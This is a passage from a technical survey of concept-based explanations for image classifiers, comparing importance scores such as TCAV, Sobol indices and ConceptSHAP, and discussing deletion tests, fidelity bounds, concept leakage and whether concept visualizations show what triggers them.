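ACE ranks its concepts with Kim and colleagues' TCAV score, which considers what would happen to the class score if an image's activations moved slightly in the concept direction v, and counts the images for which the score would rise:

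TCAV = (number of class images with ∇g(z)·v > 0) / (number of class images)

The vector ∇g(z) contains the derivatives of the class score with respect to the activations. Only the sign of the product affects the TCAV score, as Kim and colleagues point out. A direction that raises the class score slightly in every image gets a TCAV score of 1, while one that raises it a lot in 90% of the images gets 0.9. The basketball ranking therefore means that moving towards "jersey" raised the class score in more images than moving towards "ball", but it doesn't establish that jerseys add more to the score.

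TCAV gives very little information when the last step is linear, because a concept's score can then only be 0 or 1. The derivatives are the class weights w, which are the same for every image, so a concept with vector v scores 1 if w·v is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, concept 1 scores 1 because w·v₁ = 4, and it would still score 1 if the product were 0.001. Concept 2 scores 0.

At earlier layers the derivatives differ between images, which makes the count more informative, but *CRAFT* argues that they also become noisier the further the layer is from the output. TCAV can still be useful. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with captions written into pictures, it closely followed an approximate measure of how much each network relied on the caption.

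### Sobol indices

CRAFT replaces derivatives with larger changes. It multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activation, and passes it through the rest of the network to get a class score Y. After many repetitions, it calculates the *total Sobol index* of each concept:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all random numbers except the i-th)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept i's random number varies. The index includes interactions between concepts, so it is above zero even for a concept that affects the prediction only when another concept is present.

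For the image in the example, Y = 8.8m₁ − m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers. Both have the same variance, so the indices are

S₁ = 8.8² / (8.8² + 1²) ≈ 0.987

S₂ = 1² / (8.8² + 1²) ≈ 0.013

Squaring exaggerates the difference between the concepts and removes the minus sign. A user who saw only these indices couldn't tell that concept 2 counts against the class.

Sobol indices also require a lot of computation when the dictionary is large. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied them to FaCT's dictionaries, they cut the number of random designs, which controls the accuracy of the estimate, from CRAFT's 32 to 4. Each image still required more than 32,000 passes through the network.

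### Shapley values

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply to concepts the Shapley values that HINT used to divide credit among neurons. Their score, ConceptSHAP, is based on the completeness η(S) of a group of concepts S. This is the best accuracy that they can recover from those concepts alone, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and the network's own accuracy gives 1. With m concepts, the importance of concept i is

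sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [η(S and i) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of the other concepts, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The factorials give equal weight to every order of adding the concepts. The scores add up to the completeness of the full set.

Yeh and colleagues use a logical puzzle to explain why groups of concepts matter. In its simplest version, a network predicts a class if exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept independently appears in half the images. Knowing one concept is no better than guessing, which scores 0, while knowing both gives the answer, which scores 1. The Shapley value of each concept is therefore ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0) = ½. TCAV could miss both concepts. Half the images of the class contain only the first concept, and adding more of it to these raises the class score. The other half contain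 only the second, and adding the first to these lowers the class score. By symmetry, both concepts have a TCAV score of 0.5, which counts as no effect in Kim and colleagues' significance test.

The number of groups doubles with every added concept. Yeh and colleagues found 53 concepts in a network that classifies 50 kinds of animal. That would mean 2⁵² groups for each concept, so any practical calculation must be approximate.

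A second weakness is that ConceptSHAP divides recovered accuracy, rather than a class score, among the concepts. Yeh and colleagues also tried it on a network that rates film reviews. Adding phrases from one negative concept to the reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding phrases from another lowered it only to 0.364. But the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the first misses. Both rankings could be right, since the first is based on how far a concept moves the predictions and ConceptSHAP's is based on how many correct predictions depend on it.

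### When the scores agree

Kůr and colleagues compare three simple rules for calculating a contribution:

- *Insertion* is the score with only that concept present, minus the score with no concepts.
- *Occlusion* is the score with all the concepts, minus the score without that one.
- *Gradient-times-input* is the concept's coefficient times the derivative of the score with respect to it.

They prove that all three give the same result if the path from the concepts to the class score is *affine*, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The contributions and the constant then add up to the score of the reconstructed activation. In the example, removing concept 1 lowers the score from 7.8 to −1, so occlusion gives 8.8, the same as coefficient times weight.

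K-means, PCA, NMF and standard sparse autoencoders meet this condition when they take their concepts from the input to the final linear layer. Some of them find the coefficients by a non-linear procedure, but the condition applies only to the steps after that. A further non-linear layer generally breaks the condition, as does the softmax function that turns class scores into probabilities.

The three rules can then disagree badly. Suppose a later layer caps the evidence for basketball at 1, and jerseys and the ball would each supply 1 on their own. Insertion gives each concept 1, for a total of 2. Occlusion gives each 0, because the other concept keeps the score at the cap, and gradient-times-input also gives 0. Shapley values for this class score would be ½ each, which correctly add up to 1 but don't show that either concept alone would have been enough.

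Kůr and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the difference between the sum of the contributions and the score. The bound depends on how sharply the path curves and how large the coefficients are. In a test on a ResNet-50 with a non-linear decoder, it was hundreds or thousands of times larger than the actual error, so it is of little practical use for deciding whether to trust a particular explanation.

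Fel and colleagues' *A Holistic Approach* also compares importance scores, using three tests. *Concept deletion* sets coefficients to zero, starting with the most important concept, and an importance score does better the faster the class score falls. *Concept insertion* starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them, and an importance score does better the faster the class score rises. The third test removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the class score with the total importance of the group. For concepts in the second-to-last layer, occlusion, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and RISE are optimal in all three tests. Integrated gradients average the derivative as the coefficients grow from zero, and RISE averages the class score over random masks that leave the concept in place.

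The proof relies on contributions adding up at this layer, so deleting the largest one first makes the class score fall fastest. TCAV's derivative doesn't guarantee this optimal ranking because it leaves out the concept's coefficient. It therefore ranks a concept with a large weight high even in an image where the concept is barely present. The theorem takes the concepts as given, so an optimal ranking doesn't show that the concepts are useful.

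A concept's contribution differs from image to image, which a class average can hide. Fel and colleagues therefore count how often each concept is the most important one in an image, and how accurate the network is on those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. In some of the others it was a pile of round, yellow objects, and the network classified only 40% of those images correctly. The most important concept in an image can therefore be an unreliable sign of the class.

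### Reading contributions from a concept layer

Ante-hoc models with a linear last step, such as ProtoPNet and BotCL, don't need these estimates. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight for the class, and the contributions add up to the class score of the classifier that people use. The same applies to models that add a linear classifier to discovered concepts, such as Discover-then-Name and UCBM.

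However, these contributions are harder to interpret when concepts are correlated. Suppose the scores for "jersey" and "ball" are always equal. Weights of 4 and 0 then give the same predictions as 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. A penalty on the sum of the weights can't distinguish between these options, since the sum is always 4. A user who saw a weight of 0 for the ball would conclude that it was irrelevant, when another training run might have given it a weight of 4. The contribution correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but the split between correlated concepts is partly arbitrary.

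Concepts often overlap, though they are rarely perfectly correlated. Kim and colleagues found that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions that are far from perpendicular. To address this, they train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of examples directly, which gives a direction from one concept to the other. An analyst can use this direction to compare the two hair colors, but not to measure how much each contributes separately.

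In SENN and FaCT, the weights change with the input, so removing a concept can change the output even if the concept's own contribution is zero. In the earlier B-cos example, the unit with weights (1, 0) had inputs 3 and 4 and an output of 1.8, to which the second input contributed nothing. If the second input were set to zero, the input vector would align exactly with the weights, and the output would rise to 3.

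### Tests that add or delete concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's ranking on 1,000 validation images from its 100 classes. They divided each image into segments, assigned each segment to the nearest concept, and then removed or added the concepts in order of importance. Removing the top five caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Adding only the top five brought accuracy to about 80% of its original level. For comparison, they plotted the results for random and reversed orders.

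"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" also tested whether the arrangement of the concepts mattered. The test used 100 images per class, each made by placing examples of the class's four most important concepts at random on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Chance is 0.1%, not the 0.001% printed in the paper. Basketball jerseys were among the patterns that seemed to be enough for a correct classification, which is better evidence that they matter than their TCAV rank is.

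When the network classifies a stitched image correctly, this is strong evidence that the concepts are enough for the prediction. The image looks nothing like a training photograph, so the network is unlikely to have relied on anything else. A misclassification is weaker evidence that the concepts are not enough, because the network may need them in their usual arrangement or may have failed only because the image is unusual.

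Removing a concept from an image also removes pixels, so a concept may seem important only because it covers a large area. To account for this, Grobrügge and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of pixels masked, using 500 validation images from ten ImageNet classes. With their method, HU-MCD, accuracy fell faster as concepts were deleted and rose faster as they were inserted than with ACE or MCD, although MCD came close in places. ACE was hardly better than a random order at insertion.

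It is unclear how much of HU-MCD's lead comes from its importance scores. The three methods masked different regions, since each had discovered its own concepts. HU-MCD and MCD also scored each concept separately for each image, while ACE used one TCAV score per concept for the whole class. That puts ACE at a disadvantage on any image that isn't typical of its class.

Comparing several scores on the same concepts avoids this problem. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV on more than 100,000 images and found steeper deletion and insertion curves with Sobol indices. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's contributions with Sobol indices and *saliency* (the derivative of the class score) on eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. Deleting concepts in the order of FaCT's contributions reduced the top class score and overall accuracy fastest, especially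 at earlier layers. Sobol indices might have done better with more than four random designs, but the computation they require is itself a reason to prefer contributions that the model supplies directly.

At the earliest layer Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested, accuracy collapsed after they deleted only a few concepts. These concepts were always active and seem to represent the average activations. Accuracy no longer collapsed when the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, though FaCT's contributions still gave the steepest curves.

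That collapse illustrates a general problem with deletion tests. Subtracting the average from an activation probably gives the later layers an input unlike any they have processed, and the network may fail for that reason, whether or not the deleted concept was evidence for the class. Masking pixels has the same drawback, and Grobrügge and colleagues note that many of the colours used to fill the gaps are not neutral. With NMF, activations at least stay non-negative after a deletion, but there may still be no photograph that could produce them.

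Unfamiliar activations do not distort the calculation at the last layer, because it is only a weighted sum. But the best ranking there is known in advance, so a good deletion curve only confirms that the researchers calculated the contributions correctly. The test could reveal something new at earlier layers, but a steep curve there may partly reflect how the network responds to unfamiliar activations. Using the same concepts for every importance score reduces this problem but does not remove it, because different deletion orders also produce different activations.

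Photographs of basketball games without jerseys would better test whether the network needs jerseys. Such photographs are rare in the training data, so someone would have to collect them.

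## Faithfulness to the classifier

Faithfulness depends on whether the concepts reproduce the classifier's outputs and whether the picture shown for a concept depicts what triggers it. A method that ranks jerseys above the ball can fail on either count. Its concepts may miss information that the classifier uses, in which case the ranking applies to a slightly different model. Or the crops that illustrate a concept may all contain jerseys, while the concept responds to the polished floor behind the players.

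### The case for building concepts in

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Applied to concepts, the argument has three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first.
2. A second model can differ from the first.
3. If a classifier computes its prediction from concepts, the prediction cannot bypass them.

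Chen and colleagues defended ProtoPNet by arguing that prototypes extracted after training take no part in the classifier's computation, so explanations based on them are not always faithful. According to Poeta and colleagues, the main drawback of post-hoc methods is that they can't guarantee that the network uses the concepts.

Rudin states the second premise more strongly: "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't be sure when.

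An explanation model can match all of a classifier's predictions and still be unfaithful, because the two models may use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

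The first premise only partly fits concept discovery. ProPublica built a new model and chose its own inputs. In concept discovery, the second model, f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x)))), keeps both parts of the original network, h and g, and differs only because of what the encoder E and decoder D lose. MCD keeps a remainder, so nothing is lost and the outputs match exactly. This contradicts the literal claim that explanations "must be wrong", but the remainder has no interpretation. Rudin's claim therefore holds in a weaker form, that the part people can understand is usually incomplete.

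Poeta and colleagues' objection is strongest for concepts that people supply. They report a test on bird photographs in which linear classifiers recognised labelled attributes from an ordinary network's activations with 91% accuracy, compared with 97% for a network that had learned the attributes in training. The ordinary network had encoded much of this information, but the test can't show whether the network used it to classify the birds. Discovered concepts at least come from the network's own activations, though later layers may still not use them.

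### Fidelity and completeness

*Fidelity* measures how closely f_A matches the original classifier f. *Completeness* is whether the concept scores retain enough information for some decoder to recover the classifier's predictions. A poor decoder lowers fidelity but leaves completeness unchanged, because the information is still in the concept scores.

Yeh and colleagues measure completeness in three steps. They multiply the activation of each image patch by each concept direction and set small products to zero, since a low product only means the concept is absent. A small network with 500 hidden units then learns to turn these products back into activations, and the unchanged later layers of the classifier predict a class from them. The completeness score η, which ConceptSHAP divides among the concepts, is the accuracy of these predictions, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and matching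 the original classifier scores 1. With 50 equally common classes, guessing is right 2% of the time. If the original classifier is 90% accurate and the reconstructed activations give 79%, the score is (79 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.875.

Kůr and colleagues point out that this score compares predictions with the true labels. Like UCBM's accuracy, it can therefore be perfect even when the two predictions disagree on some images.

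Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to discover concepts. With the classifier fixed, they train the concept directions and the small network to maximise

log P(correct class, given the concepts) + λ₁ · closeness − λ₂ · overlap

Closeness is the average similarity between a concept and its K nearest image patches, where K is half the average number of images per class. Overlap is the average similarity between different concepts. The first term makes the set complete, and the other two favour coherent, distinct concepts. On an artificial dataset with known concepts, this method retrieved them more accurately than ACE and the other methods compared.

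A set of concepts can score high on completeness even if nobody can understand them. Yeh and colleagues suggest that such a set would still be informative, since it may mean that the network relies on patterns people find hard to understand.

### A bound on the error

Kůr and colleagues connect completeness and fidelity to reconstruction, the quantity that most post-hoc methods minimise:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L · reconstruction error

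Each error is a root mean square over a set of images. The reconstruction error compares the activations with their reconstructions, and the fidelity error compares the outputs of f and f_A. The completeness error is the smallest difference from f that any function of the concepts can achieve. It can't exceed the fidelity error, because the decoder followed by the classifier's later layers is one such function. L is the largest factor by which those later layers can magnify a change in the activations. For a single class score from a linear layer, L is the length of the weight vector w.

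In the earlier example, NMF approximated the activation (4, 3, 1) as (4.4, 2.2, 1), and the class weights were (1, 2, −1). The original score is 9 and the reconstructed one is 7.8, a gap of 1.2. The bound is

L = √(1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.45

reconstruction error = √(0.4² + 0.8² + 0²) ≈ 0.89

L · reconstruction error ≈ 2.19

The gap would have reached 2.19 only if the error had pointed exactly along the class weights.

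Suppose a second image has activation (4.4, 2.2, 1). Both images then have the same concept coefficients, 2.2 and 1, but the classifier gives them scores of 9 and 7.8. Any function of the coefficients must return the same number for both. The best choice is 8.4, which is off by 0.6 for each image, so the completeness error is 0.6. Over the two images, the fidelity error is about 0.85 and the bound about 1.55. A better decoder could lower the fidelity error, but not below 0.6, because the coefficients don't distinguish the two images.

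The same reasoning can show that the reconstruction doesn't change a prediction. The rival class from the earlier example has weights (1, 1, 0) and scores 7, so the winning class leads by 2. The difference between the two weight vectors is (0, 1, −1), with length 1.41, so the reconstruction can change the lead by at most 1.41 · 0.89 ≈ 1.26. The winning class therefore stays ahead, with its lead reduced to 1.2.

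Kůr and colleagues tested the bound on a ResNet-50 with five ways of extracting concepts, including PCA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound, and at the last grid of activations it was about a tenth. Most of the reconstruction error was in directions that barely affected the class scores, and errors at different grid locations partly cancelled out.

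They also trained new final layers on the concepts to see how much unused information the concepts contained. This reduced the error by at most about 9%, so most of the mismatch seems to come from information the concepts leave out, although a more powerful final layer might recover more.

### Matching predictions as well as activations

If most reconstruction error is harmless, minimising all of it equally is inefficient. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a second term to NMF:

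½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(g(A) || g(UVᵀ))

The KL divergence, which StylEx also uses, compares the class probabilities before and after reconstruction. FACE alternately adjusts the coefficients U and the directions V to lower the total loss, and sets any negative entries to zero after each step.

The bound holds for any given classifier, though it may be too loose to be useful. Bhusal and colleagues write that a small reconstruction error alone gives no control over predictions. Their example is consistent with the bound because it multiplies the class scores by an arbitrarily large factor, which would make L arbitrarily large too.

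They compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on two networks, with 25 concepts per class. The images came from ten ImageNet classes, five classes of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and four attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Lower is better in every column:

| Dataset | Method | ResNet-34: reconstruction error | ResNet-34: KL | MobileNetV2: reconstruction error | MobileNetV2: KL |
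|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.117 | 0.469 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.191 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.221 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.111 | 0.631 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.192 | 0.793 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.166 | 0.296 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.135 | 0.121 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.247 | 0.160 |
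| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.156 | 0.022 |

ICE always reconstructs the activations best, but FACE always has the lowest KL divergence. This is expected, since FACE is the only one of the three methods that minimises it. The gain varies a lot. FACE lowers the divergence by a factor of five or more on CelebA, but by only 0.02 compared with CRAFT on ImageNet with the ResNet-34.

The KL divergence also limits the total absolute change in the class probabilities to at most √(2 · KL). For FACE's KL of 0.220, the average change is therefore at most 0.66 out of a possible 2, which still allows substantial changes. In practice, the top prediction was more stable than this bound guarantees. With the ResNet-34, FACE preserved every correct prediction, while CRAFT preserved only 40% for the class "train". But the tests used only images that the network had classified correctly, and users often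 want an explanation because the network made a mistake.

The weight λ needs tuning. On ImageNet and COCO, a value of 10⁻⁵ was enough to help, but values of 1,000 or more made the explanations much worse in tests that delete and insert concepts. On CelebA, results kept improving as λ rose to about 100,000. FACE works only with convolutional networks, and Bhusal and colleagues haven't tested whether people can understand its concepts.

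FACE and CRAFT sometimes identify different concepts as important. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the body fur. For grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, while FACE highlighted the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features, but matching the network's predictions doesn't establish this.

The worked example shows why, because its reconstruction (4.4, 2.2, 1) can be written in two ways. It is 2.2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 0, 1), with contributions of 8.8 and −1, and also 1.2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(2, 1, 1), with contributions of 4.8 and 3. Both versions use only non-negative numbers and give a score of 7.8, so they have the same fidelity, but the second concept counts against the class in the first version and in favour of it in the second. As with COMPAS, matching the classifier's output doesn't show how the classifier reached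 it. Requiring high fidelity can rule out explanations that lose too much information, but it can't show which of the remaining ones is right.

### Extra information in concept scores

An ante-hoc model whose predictions pass through a concept layer has zero fidelity error by construction, since no separate model approximates the classifier. All the information must pass through the concept scores, but because of concept leakage, the scores may also hold information unrelated to their concepts.

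Suppose a model has a score for "black wings", and two bird species both have them. During training, the network learns to output 0.90 for one species and 0.98 for the other, based on the shape of their tails. A user would read both scores as "present". But a final layer that multiplies the score by 100 and subtracts 94 gets −4 for one species and 4 for the other, which separates them perfectly. The explanation attributes the decision to black wings, although it depended on the shape of the tail.

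Poeta and colleagues describe experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues from 2021 that found leakage in two kinds of model with labelled concepts. Three remedies failed to prevent it:

- training the concepts first and the final classifier afterwards
- adding unlabelled concepts to hold the remaining information
- removing correlations between the concepts during training

The two surveys that describe this study disagree about leakage. Poeta and colleagues write that it comes from soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, while Sinha and Zhang write that hard scores, which are exactly 0 or 1, leak more. Poeta and colleagues' account is more plausible, because a hard score has no decimals that could hold extra information.

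Another remedy that Sinha and Zhang describe is a side channel, which lets the final classifier use the image as well as the concepts. The concept scores then no longer need to contain all the information used for the prediction. However, the prediction can bypass the concepts, so the model loses the property that was supposed to make it faithful.

These experiments all used labelled concepts, so they don't directly measure leakage in discovered ones. The mechanism should still apply, because it requires only continuous scores and a training objective that rewards correct classification. BotCL has both, and it lost accuracy when a stronger penalty pushed its scores towards 0 or 1. A labelled concept's score leaks if it carries more information than the label. Discovered concepts have no labels, so their scores can only be compared with what people infer from the concepts' examples.

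Methods such as CRAFT are less likely to hide class information in this way, because NMF only reconstructs the activations of a fixed network. Yeh and colleagues' method and FACE bring back some of that risk, because both adjust their concepts to get the predictions right.

### Whether the picture shows the trigger

ProtoPNet's pictures rely on the assumption that patches with similar vectors also look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this assumption can fail. ProtoPNet's comparison of patches was misled by specially designed noise in one experiment and by JPEG compression artefacts in another. The JPEG result is more worrying in practice because it doesn't require a deliberate attack, and photographs from two hospitals or two cameras can easily differ in compression.

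Chen and colleagues had reported that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. This is compatible with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding, because Chen and colleagues looked at the closest patches in an ordinary dataset, while Hoffmann and colleagues looked for images on which the comparison fails. A prototype whose closest patches look alike can still match a patch in a new image that looks different.

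Manipulated images can mislead other concept methods. Poeta and colleagues describe attacks on post-hoc explanations that made stripes seem unimportant for "zebra" without changing the classification. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks on concept bottleneck models that removed or introduced a concept without changing the predicted class. Both sets of attacks used labelled concepts, but they suggest that building concepts into a model doesn't protect its explanations from manipulation.

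A visualization can also highlight the wrong area. Methods that work with a grid of activations usually enlarge it to the size of the image, so each location in a 7 by 7 grid covers about 2% of the image. But each location receives information from a much larger region. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, Yeh and colleagues report a region of 164 by 164 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 54% of the image. The score for a highlighted beak may therefore depend partly on the branch the bird is sitting on. In 2024, Sacha and colleagues published a benchmark for this *spatial misalignment* in prototype networks, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite as a reason to distrust such visualizations.

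Concept bottleneck models have a related problem. Sinha and Zhang report that in 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues made a heatmap for each concept and found that the maps included the background as well as the relevant part of the image. Some heatmaps are unreliable, so the maps could be wrong. Raman and colleagues later avoided that doubt by covering the part of the image that contained a concept. The models still gave scores for the concept, presumably because they inferred the hidden part from the rest of the picture.

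A network trained on concept labels can learn to predict "hooked beak" from anything that tends to accompany hooked beaks. Discovered concepts are learned without labels, but their example images can mislead users in a similar way. If hooked beaks and open sea occur together in all of a concept's top images, a user will probably name the concept after the beak, even if it responds to the sea.

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, measured how often the concept most important to a post-hoc concept bottleneck model's prediction is present in the image. They used the 112 labelled attributes of CUB as concepts and ranked them by score times weight. In correctly classified images, the top-ranked concept was present only 55% of the time. For one American redstart, the top-ranked concept was "white throat", although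 the bird's throat was black.

The ranking method may explain part of this result. The scores can be negative, and a negative score multiplied by a negative weight counts in favour of a class. "White throat" could therefore rank as important for a redstart because the bird's throat isn't white, which would be reasonable evidence for that class.

The location results are harder to explain away. Aysel and colleagues made a map for each concept, kept its strongest part, and checked whether this contained the centre of the relevant body part:

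| Share of the image kept | Centre inside, for the most important concept | Expected if the region were random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps did only slightly better than chance. One map for "grey leg" covered the bird's whole body, and one for "blue crown" highlighted the area around a leg.

These numbers don't necessarily apply to discovered concepts. The method learned each direction from whole photographs, so nothing tied the direction for "grey leg" to the leg. ICE and MCD learn theirs from single locations in the grid, which should tie them more closely to specific parts of the image. The test also can't distinguish a wrong map from a wrong name. If the direction for "blue crown" actually responds to legs, the map is faithful and only the name is wrong.

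### Tracing a concept to its pixels

FaCT uses the exact pixel contributions that B-cos layers provide instead of enlarged grids. If a branch adds to the score of a "beak" concept, the branch appears in the picture. This answers the objection about spatial misalignment and shows the user when something other than a concept's apparent subject raised its score.

FaCT doesn't answer Hoffmann and colleagues' objection that two patches can look different and still activate the same concept. An exact map of each only makes the mismatch easier to notice. FaCT also works only with B-cos networks.

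CRAFT uses a simpler safeguard when it searches for concepts. It passes each crop through the network separately, so nothing outside the crop can affect the activation. Each crop in its gallery therefore shows the network's entire input, although a crop of a wheel and some road doesn't show which of the two mattered. ProtoPNet's prototypes take part in the prediction, but its patches come from whole photographs, so pixels outside a patch may have affected its activation. CRAFT loses its advantage when it explains a whole photograph, because it then needs a heatmap to locate the concept.
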